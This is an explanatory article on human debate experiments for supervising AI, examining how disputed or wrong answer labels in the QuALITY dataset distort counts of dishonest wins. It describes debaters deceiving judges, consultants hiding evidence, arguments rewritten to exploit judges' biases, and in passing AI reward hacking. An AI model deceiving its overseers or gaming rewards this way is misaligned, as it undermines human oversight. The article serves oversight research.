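# Ambiguous questions and disputed answer labels in human debate experiments

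## How a QuALITY debate works and what a dishonest win can mean

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their work. Two AI systems defend different answers to the same question, each attacks the other's case, and a human judge decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes this as a zero-sum game, so each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The paper compares debate to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a master's move was good, but if a second master plays against it to the end of the game, the novice can count the score. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues left the question of whether this holds in any particular setting to experiment.

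The language models of the time could not argue well enough for anyone to run that experiment. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed using people in all three roles instead, with two debaters standing in for AI systems that know more than their supervisor and a judge who knows less. They also listed what a test question needs. First, the experimenters must know the true answer from a source other than the debate, or they cannot tell whether the judge got it right. The false answer must also be plausible, the debaters must know more than the judge, the judge must be able to check some facts, and the full case for the truth must be too long to write out in the debate.

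Reading comprehension meets these conditions easily, because the debaters can read a story that the judge can't see. Many experimenters have used QuALITY, a dataset of four-option multiple-choice questions on texts of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), many of them science-fiction stories. In QuALITY, one option per question is labeled correct, based on the judgments of the person who wrote the question and the annotators who checked it. That option is the marked answer, whether or not it is correct.

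The speaker in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains the reasoning behind this design, which researchers call sandwiching. Nobody can yet score a judge on questions that no human can answer, so the experimenters test whether debate can help an uninformed person answer as well as an informed one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that the judge's ignorance is artificial, since it comes from a rule about who may read the text. Anyone who doubts a marked answer can therefore read the story to check it.

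### One debate from start to finish

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran such an experiment at New York University between February and August 2023. Nineteen people, twelve of them undergraduates from the university's debating team, served as both debaters and judges. For each debate, the researchers cut the four options down to two, the marked answer and a wrong option called the distractor, and assigned one to each debater. The honest debater defends the marked answer, and the dishonest debater defends the distractor. These names refer only to the assignment, since either debater may say things that are true or false.

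One debate was about "The Cool War", a story in which a Soviet spy, Pashkov, and an American rival, Colonel James, keep impersonating each other. The question was why Pashkov sold small arms to the Cubans. Debater A argued for the answer marked correct, that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans. Debater B argued for the distractor, that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge, who had not seen the story, started at 50 per cent for each answer.

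Both debaters then wrote their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. Michael and colleagues settled on this in pilot runs because whoever speaks first tends to frame the question, and a dishonest debater who speaks second can build a narrative around the honest one's. Each turn can be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters quoted verbatim from the story. The interface highlights these quotations in yellow so that the judge knows they are genuine, while the rest of the turn is the debater's unverified claims. The stories average 27,700 characters, so one round of quotations from both debaters can reveal at most about 1.8 per cent of an average story.

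Debater A quoted a passage in which two Cuban agents have been caught with a cache of arms and complain that a Russian framed them. Debater B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge went to 70 per cent for B, explaining that A's evidence had not mentioned arms, although it had.

After the openings, the debaters speak in sequence. Between rounds the judge writes to them, asks for particular quotations and states a new pair of probabilities, all of which they can see. This allowed A to protest about the judge's slip, and the judge admitted it and moved to 60 per cent for A. In the next round A quoted the decisive passage, in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he stole from the Cubans on the seat of a stolen car. B kept quoting the arms sale. The judge noticed that all of A's evidence came later in the story than B's and that B had not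 contested it, moved to 99 per cent for A, and ended the debate.

If the judge had stopped after the opening statements, the distractor would have won because the judge had misread a quotation. A dishonest win is a debate in which the judge ends up favouring the distractor.

### How the judge is scored

The judge decides when to stop, and each extra round costs a little. Michael and colleagues scored judges by

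$$S_j = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t$$

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally puts on the marked answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is zero. A judge who stays at 50 per cent and stops at once gets −1, and one who ends with only 1 per cent on the marked answer gets about −6.6, so confident mistakes are very expensive. The rule is strictly proper, meaning that a judge maximises the expected score only by reporting what he or she really believes.

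In "The Cool War" the judge read two rounds and asked for more each time, for a score of log₂(0.99) − 0.10, or about −0.11. Stopping after the openings, with 30 per cent on the marked answer, would have given about −1.74. The researchers set the penalty at 0.05 per round so that a judge at 90 per cent confidence would still benefit from another round if it raised that confidence by only two points. Debaters receive log₂ of the probability that the judge gives to their own option. They have no penalty for length, because it would encourage debaters who expect to lose to do so quickly.

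The formula measures a judge's confidence against the marked answer, whether or not the story supports that answer. A judge who correctly rejects the marked answer with 95 per cent confidence scores about −4.3. The researchers therefore told judges to predict which option the question writer had marked.

### Consultancy and the main results

Michael and colleagues tested what the second debater adds by running a comparison condition called consultancy. The judge still sees two options but talks to a single expert, the consultant, who argues for the marked answer half the time and the distractor the other half. The consultant is limited to 1,500 characters and 500 characters of quotation per round, twice a debater's limits, so each round has the same amount of text in both conditions. The design imitates a bad case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training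 a model on people's ratings of its outputs. If raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training rewards the model for sounding truthful.

The researchers also ran "The Cool War" as a consultancy, with the consultant arguing for the distractor. Over eleven speeches, the consultant kept returning to Pashkov's line about disturbances near the United States. Asked what the other side might say, the consultant conceded that the Cubans had been caught with arms but never showed the judge the passage about the planted invoice, and there was no opponent to do so. The judge remarked that evidence might be hidden and ended at 60 per cent for the distractor.

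Judges reached the marked answer in 84 per cent of 154 human debates and 74 per cent of 96 human consultancies. The difference is statistically significant, but not overwhelmingly so (p = 0.04). When the consultant argued for the distractor, judges were wrong 40 per cent of the time. The average score was −0.89 in debate and −1.24 in consultancy, so the average consultancy judge would have scored higher by declaring 50 per cent at the start and ending the session there.

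At 84 per cent accuracy, the honest debater lost about 25 debates. Only some of these losses were confident errors by the judge. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023), one of the study's authors, said that judges confidently chose the wrong answer on 6 or 7 per cent of questions, which he found worrying after months of practice and feedback. But "wrong" in these figures means "different from the marked answer", and a judge can choose a different answer for several reasons.

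### Five causes of a dishonest win

One invented story can illustrate all of them. Captain Voss shuts down her freighter's engine an hour short of a mining station and tells the crew that it is overheating. The ship drifts in a day late. Near the end, she writes in her log that the gauge had read normal all along and that she wanted the customs inspector gone before she docked. The question is why she shut down the engine. The answer marked correct is that she was avoiding the inspector, and the distractor is that the engine was overheating.

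People who work on oversight worry about the case where the deception succeeds. The dishonest debater quotes what Voss told the crew and falsely claims that the log entry concerns an earlier voyage. The honest debater says this is false, but no passage short enough to quote establishes the date, and the judge believes the dishonest debater.

A dishonest debater can also win because the honest debater or the judge makes a mistake. The honest debater might overlook the log entry and argue from Voss's shifty manner, or quote the entry to a judge who thinks it refers to an engine that has already been repaired. Irving and Askell saw this kind of mistake in an informal debate on theoretical computer science. The judge misunderstood the question and picked the lying debater. The error was easy to correct, but the honest debater couldn't see what the judge was thinking and never corrected it. In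 a second debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout.

Deception and mistake shade into each other, since a lie usually gets through because somebody failed to answer it. What separates them is whether a better reply was available. Practice ought to reduce the mistakes, while a lie that survives the best possible reply would count directly against the claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell. (Practice helps liars too, which is why Irving and Askell wanted to know whether the *winning* strategy is honest, and not merely whether honest people tend to win.)

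Now suppose that the question writer skimmed the ending, missed the log entry and marked "overheating" as correct. The question is mislabelled, meaning that its marked answer is wrong on a careful reading of the text. The honest debater has to defend a falsehood, while the dishonest debater can quote the log entry. The judge reads it and votes for the distractor. The experimenters record a failure, even though the debate led the judge to the right answer, as the inventors of debate hoped it would.

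Other questions are arguable, meaning that careful readers could defend more than one answer. An example is whether Voss feels relieved or ashamed when she docks. In the last scene she laughs with the dockmaster and then cannot look at him. The question writer marked "relieved" as correct, but a judge who chooses "ashamed" has not been misled.

A question may also be ill-posed because it presupposes something false, specifies too little, or offers no correct option. For example, a question might ask, "Why did Voss bribe the inspector?" when Voss never met him in the story. If the options are "to protect her crew" and "to keep her licence", the judge can only guess which one the question writer had in mind.

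### Why the cause matters

In all five cases, experimenters see a final probability below one half on the answer marked correct. Only successful deception and mistakes by the judge or the honest debater are evidence about debate as a method of oversight, because in those cases an informed debater failed to get the truth across. Mislabelled, arguable and ill-posed questions are faults in the test itself. Only about 25 debates were lost, so moving even a handful from one group to the other changes what can be concluded from the study about lying.

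Real users will ask arguable questions, and a judge who ends up 95 per cent confident in either answer to one is overconfident even if nobody lied. Michael and colleagues raise a related worry that, in actual use, a debater might persuade the judge to frame the question in a way that works against the judge's own interests. But that is a different failure from believing a false statement about a story, and the number of dishonest wins does not measure it.

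Wrong labels can also make debate look more accurate than it is. If the question writer wrongly marked "overheating" as the correct answer and the honest debater persuades the judge to choose it, the experimenters count the judge's wrong answer as a success.

Debaters can still mislead judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI-written debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side's arguments had been rewritten to exploit a weakness in human judgment, for instance with needless jargon or logical fallacies. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it accused the guilty suspect or the innocent one. A bad answer key cannot explain this shift, but the researchers kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so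 the figure tells us little about how often ordinary debaters manage this. Debate can also help people who start out misinformed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that it raised human accuracy on claims about science and technology from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, though more than two in five judgments were still wrong.

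Researchers now use debate to train models as well as test judges. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that such training makes models less likely to earn reward without doing the task. Michael and colleagues suggested training an AI judge for this purpose, possibly to predict the marked answers. A judge trained that way on the mislabelled version of the Voss question would learn to ignore the log entry.

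## How the answer labels were made and how often readers dispute them

In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) chose each question's answer label by a vote among the people they paid to write and check the questions.

### From a story to a marked answer

The 22 writers were freelancers, most with a degree or work experience in literature or teaching. Each text went to two writers, who each wrote ten questions. About three quarters of the questions that were kept are about fiction. The researchers wanted questions that nobody could answer from a single sentence, so they suggested themes such as characters' motives, or what would have happened if a character had chosen differently. Many of the resulting questions leave room for interpretation. The researchers sorted a random 500 questions by the kind of reasoning needed and judged that 27.8 per cent required readers to go beyond what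 the text states. One of their examples is "What is the tone like throughout the story?"

Five people then tried each question under a time limit, a step called speed validation. They read the question and the options first, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to choose. A blank counted as wrong. If fewer than half of the five chose the marked answer, the question went into the HARD subset, which makes up 49.9 per cent of the final dataset.

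In untimed validation, people from the same pool read the whole text and answered the questions. Most questions in the training set had three such readers, and most in the development and test sets had five. After each answer, the readers also reported whether one option was "the most correct", two or more were equally correct, or the question was unclear or unrelated to the text. All 45 validators were crowdworkers who had passed a ten-question qualification test. The researchers had deliberately made two of the ten questions ambiguous to see who would notice, and later found that a third was accidentally ambiguous.

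The marked answer is the majority choice of the untimed validators and the writer together, except that the writer's vote never breaks a tie. A question stayed in the dataset if more than half of the untimed validators chose the marked answer and more than half rated the question as clear. Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 (88.4 per cent) passed. This is a fairly low bar, because a question with three untimed validators passes even if one of them chose a different option and another thought two options were equally good.

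The writer's own label differs from the final one on 274 of the 7,620 questions, or about 4 per cent. In each of these cases, somebody who had read the whole text and thought about the question disagreed with the majority. Perhaps the writer misread the story or clicked on the wrong option, perhaps most of the validators fell for a good distractor, or perhaps both answers are defensible. (The 274 include questions that the researchers later dropped.)

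Pang and colleagues also replaced some of the votes. If a validator disagreed with the writers on 40 per cent or more of a text's questions, the researchers assumed that the validator had misunderstood the text and gave it to somebody else. They also removed validators whose accuracy in a round fell below 75 per cent and discarded their answers from that round. These are sensible precautions against careless work, but they treat disagreement with the writers as a sign of carelessness. On ten texts, new validators kept disagreeing with the writers however many times the researchers replaced them. The researchers suspected that a writer had misunderstood the text in some of these cases, and they kept all the votes.

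### How often fresh readers disagree

Pang and colleagues measured human accuracy by giving each of 367 questions on 20 texts to three people who had not worked on the question's text before. The readers' majority answer matched the marked answer on 93.5 per cent of the questions (97.0 per cent of easy questions and 89.1 per cent of HARD ones). They rated 98.5 per cent of the questions as answerable and unambiguous.

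The fresh majority missed the marked answer on about 24 questions, about 18 of them HARD. Sampling error alone gives the HARD figure a margin of roughly five percentage points either way, and the true margin is probably wider because the questions come from only 20 texts. The readers flagged only five or six questions as unclear, so on most of the 24 they thought the question had a single best answer but chose a different one from the marked answer.

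The true share of wrong labels could be above or below 6.5 per cent, because readers also make mistakes. Someone who reads the story of Captain Voss too quickly and misses her log entry will say that the engine was overheating, and so dispute a correct label. But if the writer and the validators also missed the log entry, that reader will confirm a wrong label.

Random slips are unlikely to explain all the cases where a majority of readers disagreed with the marked answer. Individual validators in the main data collection matched the marked answer 91.2 per cent of the time. If three readers each slipped independently on 8.8 per cent of questions, at least two would slip on the same question only about 2.2 per cent of the time. The actual rate of majority disagreement was about three times that. Part of the difference may arise because the 91.2 per cent figure is inflated, since those validators'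 own votes helped to decide the marked answers. Any remaining difference must come from readers' disagreements clustering on particular questions. Bad labels would produce such clusters, but so would plausible wrong answers that mislead several readers.

Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) had the same difficulty in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, which compared ways of getting crowdworkers to write hard multiple-choice questions. The best method, in which experts graded the writers' work and chose who could continue, lowered agreement among readers. Readers' majority votes matched the marked answer on 92.8 per cent of these questions, against 95.9 per cent of questions from writers whose work experts did not grade. The difference disappeared among questions on which more than 80 per cent of readers agreed (98.2 against 97.7 per cent). Nangia and colleagues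 thought that hard questions cause more reader error and that some of the low-agreement questions may also be ambiguous. Dropping the questions on which readers split removes both kinds, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes to the difference.

### Why the HARD subset may collect bad questions

Debate researchers have good reason to want HARD questions, since a judge could find the answer to an easy one by searching the text. But a hurried reader may get a question wrong either because it is difficult or because they chose a reasonable answer that the dataset counts as wrong.

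In an invented set of 1,000 questions, 20 are mislabelled and 40 are arguable. If hurried readers choose the marked answer to a mislabelled question one time in four, as they would by guessing, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least three of the five readers will choose it and keep the question out of the HARD subset. The other 90 per cent of mislabelled questions would go into HARD. If each hurried reader picks the marked answer to an arguable question two times in five, the other defensible option equally often, and something else the rest of the time, 68 per cent of the arguable questions would go into HARD. The example also assumes that enough sound questions go into HARD to make it half of the full set, as it is in QuALITY.

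| Type of question | All | HARD | Easy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mislabelled | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Arguable | 40 | 27 | 13 |
| Sound | 940 | 455 | 485 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Share mislabelled or arguable | 6% | 9% | 3% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result. Of the 60 flawed questions, 45 are HARD, or 75 per cent, so

$$P(\text{flawed}\mid\text{HARD}) = \frac{P(\text{HARD}\mid\text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed})}{P(\text{HARD})} = \frac{0.75 \times 0.06}{0.5} = 0.09$$

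In this example, a HARD question is three times as likely to be flawed as an easy one. Because half of all questions are HARD, the flawed share of the HARD subset can be at most twice that of the whole dataset, even if every flawed question is HARD.

The share of flawed questions in HARD depends on how the labels went wrong. In the Voss story, the writer marked "overheating" after missing the log entry near the end. A hurried reader who searches for "engine" will find what the captain told her crew and pick "overheating" too. If 70 per cent of hurried readers do this, only 16 per cent of such questions go into HARD. If all 20 mislabelled questions were of this type, HARD would contain about 3 of them and 27 arguable questions, making 6 per cent of it flawed, the same as the whole set. Speed validation therefore tends to put mislabelled questions into HARD when a quick search does not lead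 to the same mistake, and to leave them out when the label came from shallow reading.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect directly on images. People have relabelled all 50,000 images in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs for testing image classifiers, so Guo could select the images that classifiers got wrong and count the bad labels among them. The share of wrong labels was 11.1 per cent overall, 28 per cent among the quarter of images that one standard classifier got wrong, and 61 per cent among the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Each time a stricter selection halved the number of remaining images, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.5. QuALITY's speed validation also halves the number of questions, and the invented example happens to give a factor of 1.5. But nobody has shown that the pattern holds for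 people answering questions about stories under time pressure.

One of Guo's cases, ImageNet-A, suggests the opposite. It also started with images that a classifier had got wrong, but people then selected the clear ones. One annotator later checked the labels and found that about 10 per cent were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. QuALITY's untimed validation is a comparable human check, and it should remove some of the flawed questions that speed validation would otherwise collect.

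QuALITY's figures are consistent with flawed questions being modestly more common in the HARD set. A majority of fresh readers disagreed with the marked answer more than three times as often on HARD questions (10.9 per cent) as on easy ones (3.0 per cent). Individual validators said that a question was unclear or had no single best answer only about one and a half times as often on HARD questions (7.2 per cent) as on easy ones (4.9 per cent). If ambiguity caused most of the extra disagreement, one would expect these complaints to rise about as steeply. Readers may make more mistakes on HARD questions, or they may miss ambiguity or not report it.

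### What the bonuses rewarded

The validators had a financial reason not to report ambiguity. They earned $6.50 for a text with 20 questions, plus 50 cents for each question on which both their answer and their rating of its clarity matched the majority. The bonuses averaged $8.13 per text, more than the base pay.

A validator who thinks two options are equally good has about a half chance of matching the majority answer, whichever one they pick. If they also think there is a one-in-three chance that the majority will call the question ambiguous, rating it as clear has an expected value of about 17 cents (½ × ⅔ × 50), and reporting the ambiguity about 8 cents. Reporting it pays better only when the validator expects most of the others, who face the same choice, to report it too. The researchers reduced this incentive slightly by counting everyone's answer as correct when no option had a majority.

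Pang and colleagues report that individual ratings of clarity matched the majority 92.6 per cent of the time. But the majority rated at least 88.4 per cent of the questions as clear (the others were dropped), so someone who ticked "yes" every time would have matched it nearly as often. Crowdworkers may also be poor judges of question quality. When Nangia and colleagues asked people to grade questions on clarity, difficulty, creativity and the quality of the distractors, agreement was 0.65 among experts and only 0.33 among crowdworkers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

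The writers' bonus had a different effect: it encouraged them to write questions that were close to ambiguous. They earned an extra $1.20 for each question on which most untimed validators agreed with the writer's label and rated the question as clear, while most hurried readers got it wrong. A writer could meet these conditions with a question that required the whole story, or with a distractor that was almost as good as the right answer. Questions that the untimed validators found ambiguous earned no bonus, and two writers lost the work after too few of their questions met the criteria. The bonus scheme therefore relied on these validators to notice when a question was too ambiguous.

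Nobody seems to have measured how much ambiguity went unreported. In the first round, untimed bonuses depended only on the answers. Pang and colleagues published the individual ratings for the training and development sets, with batch numbers, so anyone can check whether validators reported ambiguity more often before their pay depended on the rating. This test would be imperfect because the published files omit the rejected questions and the writers received feedback between rounds.

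### Later checks of the labels

No one appears to have had careful readers check a random sample of QuALITY and count the wrong labels. Pang and colleagues did not correct any labels in their later releases either. Both updates in June 2022 changed only the versions of the texts without web formatting.

An, Gong and colleagues (2023) came closest to an audit when they checked 202 QuALITY questions for annotation errors. The questions were for *L-Eval*, a collection of tests for AI models that read long texts. They had Claude-100k, an AI model that could read a whole story at once, answer each question and explain its answer. They relabelled or removed a question when the model's response strongly contradicted the marked answer or indicated that the text did not settle the question. They don't report how many they changed, and the method would miss any wrong label that matched the model's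 answer.

*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a correction of another benchmark for long documents, has the same limitation. It examined questions that one AI system had answered confidently but scored zero on, because errors concentrate there, and it acknowledges that the error rate for the whole benchmark is still unknown. In about 95 cases, a capable system disagreed with the answer key, but the researchers left the key unchanged because they could not prove it wrong.

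Error rates from other reading tests are a poor guide to QuALITY's. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes an audit that found problems in up to 30 per cent of examples from three popular reading-comprehension datasets. Most of the problems arose because the questions were so open-ended that nobody could list every acceptable answer. QuALITY avoids much of this because readers choose the best of four options.

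For now, the 93.5 per cent from fresh readers is the best general guide to how often people who have read the text agree with the labels. It is close to the ceiling of 92.5 per cent that Michael and colleagues give for their debates. Neither figure distinguishes bad labels from readers' mistakes. Debate researchers also applied further filters before choosing their questions.

### Mistakes and real differences of interpretation

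Some disagreement about fiction would remain even if every reader were careful. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) argues that in literary studies and other fields that work with language data, ambiguity usually comes from the text itself, not from faulty measurement. In that study, people with similar backgrounds still differed substantially over which emotions a text expressed. Readers can take Henry James's novella *The Turn of the Screw*, a famous extreme case, as a ghost story or as an account of a governess who imagines the ghosts. *Sensing Ambiguity in Henry James' "The Turn of the Screw"* (2020) reports a computer analysis in which the signs of the two readings rise and fall together through the book. Voting could not establish a single correct answer to a multiple-choice question about whether the ghosts are real.

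In *ARGUS* (2026), seven students decided whether online comments counted as stories. Their agreement was only fair, and further analysis suggested that their disagreements reflected stable differences in perspective, not just random errors. But what counts as a story is partly a matter of definition, whereas many QuALITY questions are about what happened and why, and a reader can get those wrong.

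The two kinds of disagreement also occur together. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) covers a simpler task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some disagreements came from reasonable differences over how much a reader may add to what a sentence states. Others looked like mistakes, as when people accepted a conclusion because it repeated the original sentence's words. A QuALITY distractor that repeats the story's wording could mislead a tired reader in the same way.

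None of these studies tested people on long stories with four fixed options, so we can't use them to estimate what share of the disputes in QuALITY are real differences of interpretation. One way to find out would be to show each dissenting reader the passage that supports the marked answer. A reader who had overlooked Voss's log entry would change their answer, while one who thought Voss felt ashamed when she docked might know the final scene well and still disagree. QuALITY's validators answered alone, and the published data contain their choices but not their reasons.

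## How experimenters chose questions for human debates

The QuALITY dataset contains some disputed questions. The number included in a debate experiment depends on how the experimenters choose questions. Researchers at New York University ran three experiments with human debaters on QuALITY. The first two, in 2022, found no benefit from debate. The third, by Michael and colleagues in 2023, found a benefit, using different debate rules and a much stricter rule for choosing questions.

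### The single-turn experiment

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, took their questions from a draft of QuALITY. Each question had three wrong options, and the researchers wanted one that a writer could defend convincingly. They accepted a wrong option if at least three of the five hurried readers in speed validation chose it, or if more than half of the people who read the whole text named it the best distractor. They discarded a question if none of its wrong options met either condition. About half of the wrong options they used met both.

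Neither condition depends on how many full readers agreed with the marked answer. A question could still qualify if two untimed validators thought that Captain Voss felt relieved when she docked and a third thought she felt ashamed. The researchers later removed questions that QuALITY's records showed were ambiguous. This reduced the average number of questions that writers had argued per text from 14.2 to 13.3, or by about 6 per cent.

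Fourteen experienced freelance writers read the texts. For each question, a writer defended one of the two options in up to 500 characters and picked one to three short quotations, or snippets, to support it. Writers earned 10 cents for each judge they persuaded to choose a marked answer and 50 cents for each judge they persuaded to choose a distractor, but they weren't told which was which until the judging was over. On an arguable question, the writer defending the distractor may have believed their own argument.

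One question asked what clearly showed the humility of Si, a retired space pilot. The answer marked correct was that he had no idea people in the Kudos Room, a fashionable bar, would think him a celebrity. The distractor was his quaint behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. One writer quoted Si's surprise when a woman in the bar recognised his space pin. The other argued that Si cared nothing for prestige, and quoted a line saying he would have preferred a more tangible reward than the watch. That line hardly suggests humility, so the marked answer looks stronger. But the question asks for an interpretation of Si's character, which no single quotation can settle.

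The judges were 194 crowdworkers. They read the question and the two options, then had 90 seconds with the full text and another 30 to decide. Some saw only the text, some also saw both sides' snippets, and some saw the snippets and the arguments. Three people judged each question. Parrish and colleagues broke down the judges' accuracy by how the distractor had qualified:

| Who found the distractor tempting | Text only | Text and snippets | Text, snippets and arguments |
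|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hurried and full readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Full readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points, which the researchers treated as no clear effect.

The bottom row might be expected to contain arguable questions, because people who knew the whole story saw some merit in the distractor while hurried readers passed it over. Judges were least accurate on these questions in every condition, and Parrish and colleagues had no compelling explanation. Ambiguity could be part of the reason. But with snippets, judges were only one point less accurate here than on questions in the top row. If both answers had been equally defensible, a few snippets should not have closed most of the gap in accuracy.

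### Adding a round of rebuttals

In the single-turn experiment, neither writer responded to the other, so a false claim could go unchallenged. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They reused texts, questions and arguments from the first experiment and describe no new filter for the questions, so any arguable question that passed the first selection could appear again.

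Ten new writers each wrote rebuttals to the existing arguments. The researchers hired 32 freelancers as judges and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. Each judge had up to five minutes with the text and the opening arguments, gave a verdict, then had up to five more minutes with the rebuttals and gave a second verdict. In a comparison condition, judges saw the snippets without the arguments. Judges answered on a seven-point scale, with the midpoint counting as an abstention. One version of the bonuses made abstaining worthwhile for judges less than 60 per cent sure, and a second version raised the threshold to 75 per cent.

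| Final verdicts | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Snippets only, 60% version | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Snippets and arguments, 60% version | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Snippets only, 75% version | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Snippets and arguments, 75% version | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Excluding abstentions, judges in the 60 per cent version were right 81 per cent of the time without arguments and 78 per cent with them. In the 75 per cent version, judges were right 83 per cent of the time with or without arguments. Neither the arguments nor the rebuttals had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

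Four of the researchers then read four of the texts and rated everything the writers had produced for those texts, to check whether the writers had done a poor job. They concluded that the writers had not. On a ten-point scale, opening arguments averaged 7.5 when they defended the marked answer and 7.2 when they defended the distractor. The researchers also noticed that the questions fell into two broad groups.

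In the first group, one answer was clearly right and the other false. The researchers picked one such question at random as an illustration. It was about the main concern of an alien ship that had captured some humans. In both options, the ship wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed. The recipients were its masters in the answer marked correct, and bounty hunters, whom the story never mentions, in the distractor. The writer defending the distractor argued that the masters were probably bounty hunters, because bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed.

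The second group asked for general interpretations, such as the mood of a story. Several raters thought these questions were "perhaps truly debatable to a certain extent", with one answer better or more complete than the other. Parrish and colleagues suspected that such questions made reading comprehension an especially difficult test for debate. They did not report how many there were.

### Could bad questions have hidden a benefit?

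Suppose that arguments really do help judges find the truth, and raise their accuracy by *g* percentage points on questions with a right answer. A share *a* of the questions is arguable, and judges split evenly on those with or without arguments. A share *m* is mislabelled. On mislabelled questions the benefit counts backwards, because each judge who finds the truth goes down as wrong. The experimenters would measure

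$$\text{measured gain} = (1 - a - 2m)\,g$$

If 10 per cent of questions were arguable and 3 per cent mislabelled, a true gain of 10 points would be measured as 8.4 points. Such questions reduce the measured benefit, but they would have to make up most of the dataset to hide it.

The effect of the snippets supports this. In the single-turn experiment, judges answered the same questions under the same time limit with or without snippets, and snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Whatever their flaws, the labels were good enough to detect that gain. There was also room for a larger one, since judges with snippets were right about 73 per cent of the time, whereas the majority vote of fresh readers who had read the whole text matched the marked answer on 89 per cent of HARD questions.

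Arguments may also have helped on sound questions while pushing judges towards the distractor on arguable ones. The writers did get a larger bonus for winning with a distractor. But if a tenth of the questions were arguable, accuracy on those would have to fall by 45 points, from 50 per cent to 5, to hide a gain of five points on the others. If 28 per cent were arguable, about the share of QuALITY questions that call for interpretation, a fall of 13 points would be enough. A fall of that size is conceivable, though the 28 per cent figure assumes that every interpretive question is arguable. Parrish and colleagues released most of the arguments and judgments, so one could test this possibility by checking whether arguments helped on the questions where every untimed validator had agreed.

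The two-turn result is weaker evidence for or against a benefit. The experiment had only 16 judges and no text-only condition to show whether it could detect an improvement. A modest benefit could have gone unnoticed, and bad questions would have made it harder to detect.

The design of the debates offers simpler explanations. Judges in the 2022 experiments could skim the text themselves, and in a survey after the single-turn experiment, 21 of 91 said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them. Michael and colleagues point out that their judges could not see the text, could question the debaters, and could continue a debate until they were satisfied. A debater who may face another reply has more reason not to lie. Michael and colleagues also compared debate with a single consultant, whereas the 2022 experiments compared it with quotations alone and with no argument at all. Debate could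 therefore help judges more than a consultant who lies half the time, yet still help them no more than a good set of quotations.

### The stricter rule in 2023

Michael and colleagues also changed which questions judges faced, although they call the differences minor.

| | Both 2022 experiments | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Draft of QuALITY, mostly science fiction | Science fiction from the HARD subset |
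| Agreement among untimed validators | No extra requirement | All chose the marked answer |
| Context needed | No requirement | More than one or two sentences |
| Distractor | Chosen by at least three of five hurried readers, or voted best by most full readers | Voted best by the most full readers |

The second row shows the important change. If a share *p* of careful readers would choose the marked answer, and *k* validators answer independently, the chance that they all choose it is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

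| Share of readers who choose the marked answer | Chance that three validators all do | Chance that five all do |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 70% | 34.3% | 16.8% |
| 80% | 51.2% | 32.8% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 59.0% |
| 95% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

Michael and colleagues drew 59 per cent of their questions from QuALITY's training set, where three people had validated each question, and 41 per cent from the development set, where five had. Because the training set had fewer validators per question, a question that split readers evenly was four times as likely to pass there as in the development set.

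For evenly split questions, the first row of the table is too optimistic. QuALITY marks whichever answer most validators choose, so the question would also pass if all of them happened to choose the other option, which would then become the marked answer. The full chance of passing is

$$p^k + (1-p)^k$$

For an even split, that is 25 per cent with three validators and 6.25 per cent with five. The correction hardly matters once 70 per cent or more of readers favour one answer.

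The invented set of 1,000 questions gives a rough estimate of how many arguable questions should remain after the filter. Leaving aside 18 mislabelled questions for now, its HARD subset contains 27 arguable questions and 455 sound ones. Suppose that readers split evenly on the arguable questions and that 95 per cent of them choose the marked answer on the sound ones. Three unanimous validators would let through about 7 arguable and 390 sound questions, and five would let through about 2 and 352. If 59 per cent of the debates used questions passed by three validators and 41 per cent used questions passed by five, 1.2 per cent of the debates would be about arguable questions, or about two in 154, compared with 5.6 per cent before the filter.

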